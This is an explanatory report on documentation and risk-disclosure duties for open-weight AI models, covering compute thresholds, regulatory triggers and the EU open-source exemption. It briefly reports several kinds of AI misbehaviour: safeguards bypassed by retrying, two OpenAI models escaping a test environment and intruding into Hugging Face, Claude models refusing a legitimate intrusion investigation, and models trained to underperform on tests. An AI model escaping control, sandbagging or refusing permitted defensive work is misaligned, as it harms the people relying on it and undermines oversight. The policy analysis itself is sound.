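# Documentation and risk-disclosure duties for powerful open-weight AI models

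## Open-weight models and what a disclosure duty does

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Some are small enough to run on a personal device, while others come close to the best commercial products. Lawmakers worry mostly about the powerful ones. A disclosure duty requires the developer that trains and releases such a model to record facts about it and share them with the public, a regulator or the people who will build on it. These facts typically cover how the developer made and tested the model, what it can do and what could go wrong. Disclosure duties can also apply to closed models, but they work differently for open-weight models because the developer cannot take the model back once the weights are public.

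### What the weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them arithmetically with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens of text until the predictions become good, so whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or software is stored in the weights.

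The weights of an open-weight model are files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without Moonshot's knowledge or help. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose.

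A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and its weights never leave them. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the model's answers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a closed service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that between those dates, outside developers could not inspect the model, modify it or run it themselves.

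People often call open-weight models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) separates the two, placing models on a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose developers also publish information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. Open-weight models lie between, because users get the weights but not what they would need to reproduce them. The licence can also be restrictive. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in its product.

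The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, exempts some open-source models from some duties. To qualify, a model must have a free and open licence, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. An open-weight model can therefore fall outside the exemption.

### What the developer gives up by publishing

Closed developers run their models as a service and keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote that these developers can detect and disrupt misuse, control who has access, improve their safeguards as weaknesses emerge and withdraw a model altogether. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these options for that model permanently.

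A developer cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that other people run, because requests to those copies don't pass through its machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, adds that the developer then has no way to trace a particular misuse to its source. Account bans don't work either, since a person running a private copy has no account. The operator of a hosted model can give a fix to every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version, and old copies go on working for anyone who ignores it. The publisher also cannot recall those copies, because there is no "kill switch", as Hedlin (2026) puts it in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

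Some safeguards remain in a model when it is downloaded. The main one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI considers it often easy for someone who holds the weights to reverse. Attackers often don't need to reverse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, declined one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so one should read the figure with that in mind, though AISI had much the same experience with the models it tested. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly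 used data can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the added misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This barrier offers only partial protection, because one capable group can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else.

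The measures left to the developer are mostly those it can take before release. Moonshot tried one with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of tasks in exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore lowered the score by less than ten percentage points, and the released model still solved more than twice the share that K3 had.

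Users often value the developer's loss of control over an open-weight model. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that a provider can neither alter nor retire a model its users already hold. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first used Anthropic's Claude models to investigate, but they refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which gave it valuable information about how the intrusion had happened. Whether a given release does more harm than good depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already allow.

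### Who publishes the strongest models, and how far they trail

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. In September 2026 Hedlin named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. Western companies, including Mistral in France and Reflection in the United States, also publish weights.

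Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model at its release. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* gives 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 1 trillion for Kimi K2. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also gives 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the newer model is K3 with much more post-training, the stage of training that follows the main run over text. Size is thus a poor guide to danger, since K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3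 but scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's exploit test.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. To measure the gap, the institute gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

AISI measured the gap with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from work suited to a technically trained beginner to expert work. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. On a range named "The Last Ones", a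 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months. The estimate of four to seven months therefore combines results from two different tests and is not a margin of error around a single measurement.

AISI treats the results from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model may stall in a long attack through bad planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The ranges also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than the figures suggest. The comparison covers only two open-weight models and only hacking, not other areas such as biology. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

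Other estimates fall in roughly the same region, with some spread:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The research group's figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The October 2026 figure is based on GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies as the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. One possible reason is that developers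 of open models train, knowingly or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

A model that trails the frontier by only a few months can also be much less capable if the newest models have just improved sharply. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 together before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models. K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

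That advantage did not last long. On 8 December 2026, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested the models on three new ranges with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot had launched K3.1 Pro as a service in October, four months after Mythos 5, and published the weights five months after it. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become better at hacking. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

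### The five parts of a disclosure duty

The lag gives governments some warning of what will soon be downloadable, but little information about any particular release. The developer knows much more, and a disclosure duty is a way to make it share that knowledge. Every such duty sets out what triggers it, what the developer must disclose, to whom and when, and the penalty for not complying. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active for any one token, on 40 trillion tokens of text, and plans to publish the weights next month.

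The trigger is the fact that brings the developer under the duty. Lawmakers can base it on the amount of computation used in training, a measured dangerous ability, the size of the company or the number of users. The developer in the example can calculate its training computation from the three figures just given before anyone has tested the model, but it can establish dangerous abilities only by testing. The number of users is an awkward trigger for open weights because nobody can count the people running private copies.

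A disclosure duty also sets out what the developer must write. Some of the content describes the model, such as its architecture and the origin of its training data, and part of this usually appears already in the model card, the public document that accompanies a release. Other content covers which harmful tasks the model can perform and whether it can still refuse them after someone has tampered with it. If the law requires the developer only to disclose the tests it has run, a developer that ran none has nothing to disclose, whereas a duty to disclose the results of specified tests also requires the developer to run them.

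Disclosures may go to the public, a regulator or later developers who build on the model. A regulator can receive details that would help an attacker or a competitor if they were public, but then outside researchers cannot check them. Later developers need practical information, such as known flaws. The supplier of a closed model can send this to its customers, but the developer in the example will not know who has downloaded its model, so it has to include the information with the files or publish it.

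The timing of a risk report matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A report that arrives a month after a closed model's launch can still lead the company to tighten its safeguards for all users. If an open-weight developer reports a month after release, the report may help defenders prepare, but it won't change copies already downloaded. This is the main argument for making at least part of the duty apply before release, and for testing the model then in modified forms that others could make.

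The sanction for a developer that files nothing, or files something false, may be a fine, an order to correct the document or an order to take the model off the market. A withdrawal order can remove the model from the official download page but not from private machines, so sanctions have to work mainly by making developers comply beforehand. This is harder when the developer has no office or assets in the country concerned.

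A disclosure duty restricts developers less than a ban or a licensing requirement does. Under a ban, a developer may not publish the weights, even if it has documented them thoroughly. Under a licensing requirement, it may publish them only after an authority approves. Under a pure disclosure duty, it may publish even a model that its own documents describe as dangerous, as long as those documents are truthful and delivered on time. The duty still puts pressure on the developer, because officials, customers and courts can act on what they read. American debate often concerns the harsher options. Brookings argues against banning Chinese open-weight models, and Hedlin, who also opposes prohibition, reports that some safety experts expect open-weight models to be banned soon.

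In practice, disclosure duties and licences can be hard to tell apart. A law may require the developer to notify an authority and then wait thirty days, or to register the model with an office that can refuse the registration. The difference is whether the developer may publish if the authority does not reply. Once the developer has filed its papers and the waiting period has passed, a disclosure duty lets it publish, whereas a licence requires it to keep waiting for approval.

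## How a rule decides which models are covered

Most laws on powerful AI models use training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers care more about what a model can do, but a developer can't test a model before it exists, and even afterwards no single test measures general ability. Developers plan and pay for compute in advance. Compute also tends to increase with ability, since models with more parameters and more training text have usually performed better.

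The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a practical reason for using compute. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, so a law needs one threshold instead of two. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its own enforcement on them.

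### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Two come from processing the token, when the model multiplies a number by each active weight and adds the result to a running total. Training then works backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as the extra ones needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other.

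The example release has 60 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A smaller model with 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens, took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much. The AI Act's main threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between them.

Counting only active parameters can greatly lower the compute estimate for many of the largest models, which consist of numerous sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The European Commission gives a version of the formula that uses total parameters, but only for certain dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A developer that applied that version to all 2.2 trillion parameters of the example release would get 5.28 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 37 times too high and enough to cross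 every compute threshold discussed below. The Commission's more general method counts the operations the model performs in training, which for a model made of experts means counting only the active parameters.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that rate. On those assumptions, the example release would take about 8.1 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 34 days. An inspector could compare such a figure with a cloud-computing bill.

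The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in either direction. That is just narrow enough to keep either model here from crossing the threshold, since the example release could be as low as 1.01 × 10²⁵ and the smaller model as high as 9.4 × 10²⁴.

Both figures cover only the main training run, but the AI Act counts cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer near a threshold therefore has to keep counting after the main run ends. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and artificial data that anyone can access. Suppose the developer of the smaller model has it write new training text and then trains it on that text. Generating a token takes about two operations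 per active parameter and training on it takes six, so the model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 8.75 trillion such tokens.

### The triggers side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Example release (1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.2 trillion parameters) | Smaller model (7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Covered | Covered |
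| AI Act, systemic risk by presumption | More than 10²⁵ FLOP; the developer can contest | Covered unless the developer rebuts | Not covered |
| AI Act, systemic risk by designation | Commission decision under Annex XIII | Possible, but normally unnecessary | Possible |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
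| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations, and more than $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, with further tests of technology and risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| China, draft export catalogue | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Covered by its parameters | Covered only if in the top ten |

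The AI Act has two levels of duty, so there are two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many systems. This threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The Commission chose it after looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

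The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities carries what the Act calls systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties.

The developer of the example release could try to rebut the presumption by showing, with evidence such as actual or forecast test results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The example's compute of 1.44 × 10²⁵ is only modestly above it, which helps the developer, but it would be hard to argue that a model near the top of the public rankings, where Kimi K3 stood in July 2026, is not among the most advanced. The Commission does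 not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from classification. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the developer's arguments.

The European Commission can also bring a model below 10²⁵ FLOP under the extra duties by designating it, if it judges that the model matches the most advanced ones in ability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. The Commission explains in its published answers on the guidelines that this provision exists for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: parameters, training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach among businesses and the number of registered users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months,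 but needs new reasons.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training through rewards). Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks, and reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California.

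South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the decree, coverage also depends on how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

China's draft export control covers a model that meets any one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes them from the draft's annex: training with at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, wrote on the day of publication that the draft left the threshold open. That looks like a mistake, because the Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the same three tests as Token Runner. According to 荣,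 Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The figures may still change, since China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), invited comments on them until 15 November. The draft is not a disclosure law, and it leaves out technology that is already public.

The example release therefore falls under the stricter European duties and the Chinese draft, but under none of the American or Korean rules in the table. Its developer would need about 278 trillion training tokens, seven times as many as it used, to pass 10²⁶ FLOP with the same design. The European rule covers the model because of its training compute, while the Chinese draft covers it because of its total parameters. If the developer cut the total from 2.2 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion and kept 60 billion active,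 the training compute and the model's status under the AI Act would stay the same, but the Chinese draft would no longer cover the model unless it ranked in the top ten.

### Where compute misleads

Compute predicts ability best when developers train similar models in similar ways. Several common techniques can make a model more capable than its compute would predict.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student benefits from the teacher's training, but the European Commission does not require developers to count the compute used for that training in the student's total. For example, a student with 20 billion active parameters might be trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 200 billion. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 5.2 × 10²⁴. That is about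 half the AI Act's upper threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶. The total is also hard to calculate when the teacher is another company's closed model, because outsiders usually don't know its size.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This test follows the source of a model's abilities more closely than a FLOP count does, but a regulator would need to prove that the distillation took place, and a model's weights don't record which models it was distilled from.

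Heavy post-training raises a different problem. The AI Act counts the compute used for it, but a small amount can produce a large gain. DeepSeek's R1, which began the rise of Chinese models abroad in early 2025 according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), is an example. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the further training that taught it to reason step by step took about 147,000, roughly 5% as many. R1 did far better than V3 at mathematics and programming, yet the two would have looked nearly identical under a compute threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 on Moonshot's exploit test also came from post-training.

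The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model. K3's compute would therefore count toward K3.1 Pro's total, and a developer cannot reset the total by giving an improved version a new name. If someone else trains the model further, the developer's total stays the same, and they take on duties only if they use more than a third of the original compute.

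A model can also perform better with more computation at run time, which lets it reason for longer, try several approaches or check its own work. The example release uses about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so spending a billion tokens on one hard hacking problem would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one part in 120,000 of its training compute. A threshold based on training compute doesn't include this computation. The supplier of a closed model can limit how long it works on a problem, but someone who downloads a model can run it for as long as their hardware and money allow.

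Algorithmic progress affects every threshold over time because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months for language models. The European Union's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If that rate has held for the three years since, a developer could now match what then took 10²⁵ FLOP with about 4.4 × 10²³, less than a twentieth of the threshold. This is only a rough indication, because the estimate has a wide margin of error and concerns how well models predict text, not dangerous abilities.

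Chips have become faster and companies buy more of them, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold, including many that are far less capable than the best. The threshold can become too strict for these models and too lenient for smaller ones that have the capabilities lawmakers were originally worried about.

Legislators expected some of this. The AI Act empowers the European Commission to adjust the thresholds and add other indicators as technology changes, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates. But updating a threshold requires deciding what it is for. It should rise with the frontier if the aim is to cover the most advanced models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model that can, for example, help someone attack a power grid. A falling threshold would reach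 many more developers. The AI Act mostly follows the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to move over time. This approach suits closed models better than open ones, because a downloaded model that could break into a network last year can still do so after many newer models have surpassed it.

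### Alternatives to compute

Benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test questions, come closer to what lawmakers care about. The European Commission says it may use them in future to identify general-purpose models. But they are easy to distort. A developer can raise a score by training on questions like those in the test, which may be why open models lag further on private tests. Once a legal duty depends on the score, a developer can have a reason to lower it instead, and could do so by testing the model without tools, allowing it little time or training it to do badly on the relevant questions. Marketing offers some protection because companies want high scores in programming and mathematics, but it offers little for tests where customers aren't looking for a high score, such as those of knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

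A capability threshold applies a duty when a model shows a particular dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. In principle this is the best trigger, since it concerns the harm itself and would cover a small distilled model as readily as a huge one. Its main weakness is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. If the duty is to test, a developer that would rather not know can avoid it by skipping the tests. Requiring every developer to run them would burden thousands of small developers whose models pose no such danger.

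The results also depend on how hard the testers try, so a developer that wants a low score could make less effort. Filtering the training data can lower a score too. A legal threshold of 85% on Moonshot's exploit test would have covered the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro but not the filtered version that Moonshot released, even though someone with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Some proposals therefore set lower thresholds for open-weight models.

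China's top-ten test covers models by rank, so it needs no updating as the field changes and applies regardless of how a model gained its abilities. But a developer planning a model cannot know how it will rank, and the rank can change between the end of training and the release because of what competitors publish. The phrase "mainstream public evaluations" is also open to dispute, since different rankings order models differently. If a ranking lists every version separately, one company's variants could fill several places and push a competitor's model out of the top ten, even though that model is no less capable than before.

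Rank is an especially awkward measure for open-weight models. If the ranking includes closed models, an open-weight model that trails them by half a year may fall outside the top ten and still be the most capable hacking tool that anyone can download. To judge marginal risk, it is more useful to compare a new model with the best one already available for download, because a model that clearly surpasses it adds to what attackers can obtain.

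The number of users matters for harms that grow with a model's audience, such as those from bad medical advice. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and South Korea's decree uses one million daily users as one test of whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative. For open weights, download counts are a poor measure of users, because one company may download a model many times for its own machines while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. The number of users is nearly irrelevant to severe misuse, since a single capable group could do the damage.

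Developer size is the simplest trigger to administer. Companies already calculate their revenue, and a limit like California's $500 million keeps the heavier duties away from start-ups and universities that could not easily afford them. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it earns much, especially if it gives its models away. If a company with revenue of $600 million and another with $400 million published identical weights, SB 53 would impose heavier duties on the first, although the weights would be equally useful to an attacker. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the limit just by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

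Because each measure fails in different ways, how a law combines them matters as much as the thresholds it sets. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. This keeps the law narrow and predictable. Under the Chinese draft, meeting any one test is enough, which makes the rule harder to avoid but also covers models that qualify only because of their size.

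The AI Act uses a compute threshold by default and lets officials add models below it or exempt models above it. That seems the most sensible design in the table, because compute gives early warning and officials can still look at what a model does. But adding models works less well when the weights are open. The extra duties for a model below the threshold begin only when the European Commission tells the developer it has designated the model. By then, the developer could have published the weights without doing any of the extra risk assessment, and copies could have spread.

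## The exemption for open-source models and where it ends

The AI Act exempts developers from three of the five duties that other developers have if they release an open-weight model under an open-source licence and the model carries no systemic risk. The smaller model from the previous section (7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) could therefore qualify. The example release (1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP) could qualify only if its developer first persuaded the European Commission that the model carries no systemic risk.

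### The duties it lifts and the duties it leaves

Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties. The developer must write technical documentation and hand it over on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

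Under Article 54, developers based outside the Union have a fifth duty, which is to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before release. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the representative must check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

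For open-source models, Article 53(2) lifts the duties to write technical documentation and to inform downstream providers, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the changes, shows the same exemption as before.

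The drafters gave two reasons for the exemption, and the European Commission repeats both in its guidelines. Open-source models can help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information has already made it fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the text used to train the model, and nobody can tell from them whether the developer respected authors and publishers who had opted out of data mining. *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, cites this gap as the reason for keeping two duties, the copyright policy and the training summary.

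The exemption disadvantages downstream companies. A company that builds an emergency triage tool on an exempt model has its own duties under the Act. But the model's developer doesn't have to give it the information that a closed model's developer would, so the company has to rely on whatever the developer has published.

Some developers don't need the exemption because the Act doesn't cover them at all. It excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and otherwise applies when a developer supplies a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission notes in its published answers that a free release can count as commercial. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide Hugging Face wrote with Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, uses other EU texts to help identify which releases are commercial. Under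 the EU's general guidance on product rules, occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities are normally not commercial. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act treats free software similarly if its maker doesn't monetise it. Neither text settles the question for AI models, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would struggle to argue that the release is non-commercial.

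The European Commission originally planned to cover many more small open models. Its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models. The final guidelines raised it to 10²³, after the Commission dropped several models from its reference set because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research.

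### What the developer must allow, publish and give away

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission allows a developer to verify who is downloading the model as a safety measure, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may require users to credit the developer and to keep the same terms when they redistribute the model or anything they make from it.

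The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system, such as instructions and infrastructure. Much of this already appears in a good model card. The training data and code can stay private, so a model can be open source under the Act even if nobody outside the company could reproduce it.

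Finally, the developer may not charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A developer charges if it gives the model to academics for free but sells licences to businesses, or if it makes users buy support without which the model won't work. It also charges if it offers the model only on its own site and users must pay or are shown advertisements there. Requiring personal data in return for access counts too, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer that checks downloaders' identities for safety could therefore lose the exemption if it passes their details to its sales team.

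The exemption allows optional paid services. The developer of the smaller model could publish the weights and also sell a premium version with extra features, as long as the published model remained free and usable without it. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, notes that under the Act's preamble, publishing a model in an open repository does not in itself count as charging for it.

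### How real licences fare

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should meet the exemption's licence condition. Both are standard software licences that let people use, change and sell the material. MIT requires them to keep the copyright notice and licence text, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed. Hugging Face considers both likely to qualify, along with OpenMDW, a newer permissive licence written for models. A suitable licence is only one of the conditions, so a developer that uploads weights under MIT without describing the model's limitations would still not qualify for the exemption.

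Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires a company to request a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the European Commission disqualifies licences that require extra licensing above a certain number of users, and it makes no exception for high limits.

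A second problem with Llama 4 is that its use policy, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, withholds the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people living in the EU and companies based there. This denies them access altogether. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

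Such an exclusion does not necessarily free a developer from the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility for a model that someone else brings into the EU inside a product only if the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use there, including in other companies' systems. Meta's policy still lets Europeans use products that contain Llama 4, so it probably doesn't meet this condition.

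Non-commercial licences do not qualify for the exemption either. BestHub, a technology site, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax calls the licence for its M2.7 model "MIT-style" but limits free use to purposes such as personal research and local experiments. Businesses need written permission. The Commission's guidelines rule out both restricting use to non-commercial purposes and requiring a separate commercial licence.

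Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify. Willison calls it a "janky" version of the MIT licence because it makes large companies display the model's name. Like the terms the Commission rejects, this requirement depends on a company's number of users or revenue, but companies only have to give credit, which the Commission permits. The licence probably qualifies for the exemption, since a company above the limit can keep using the model without permission or payment.

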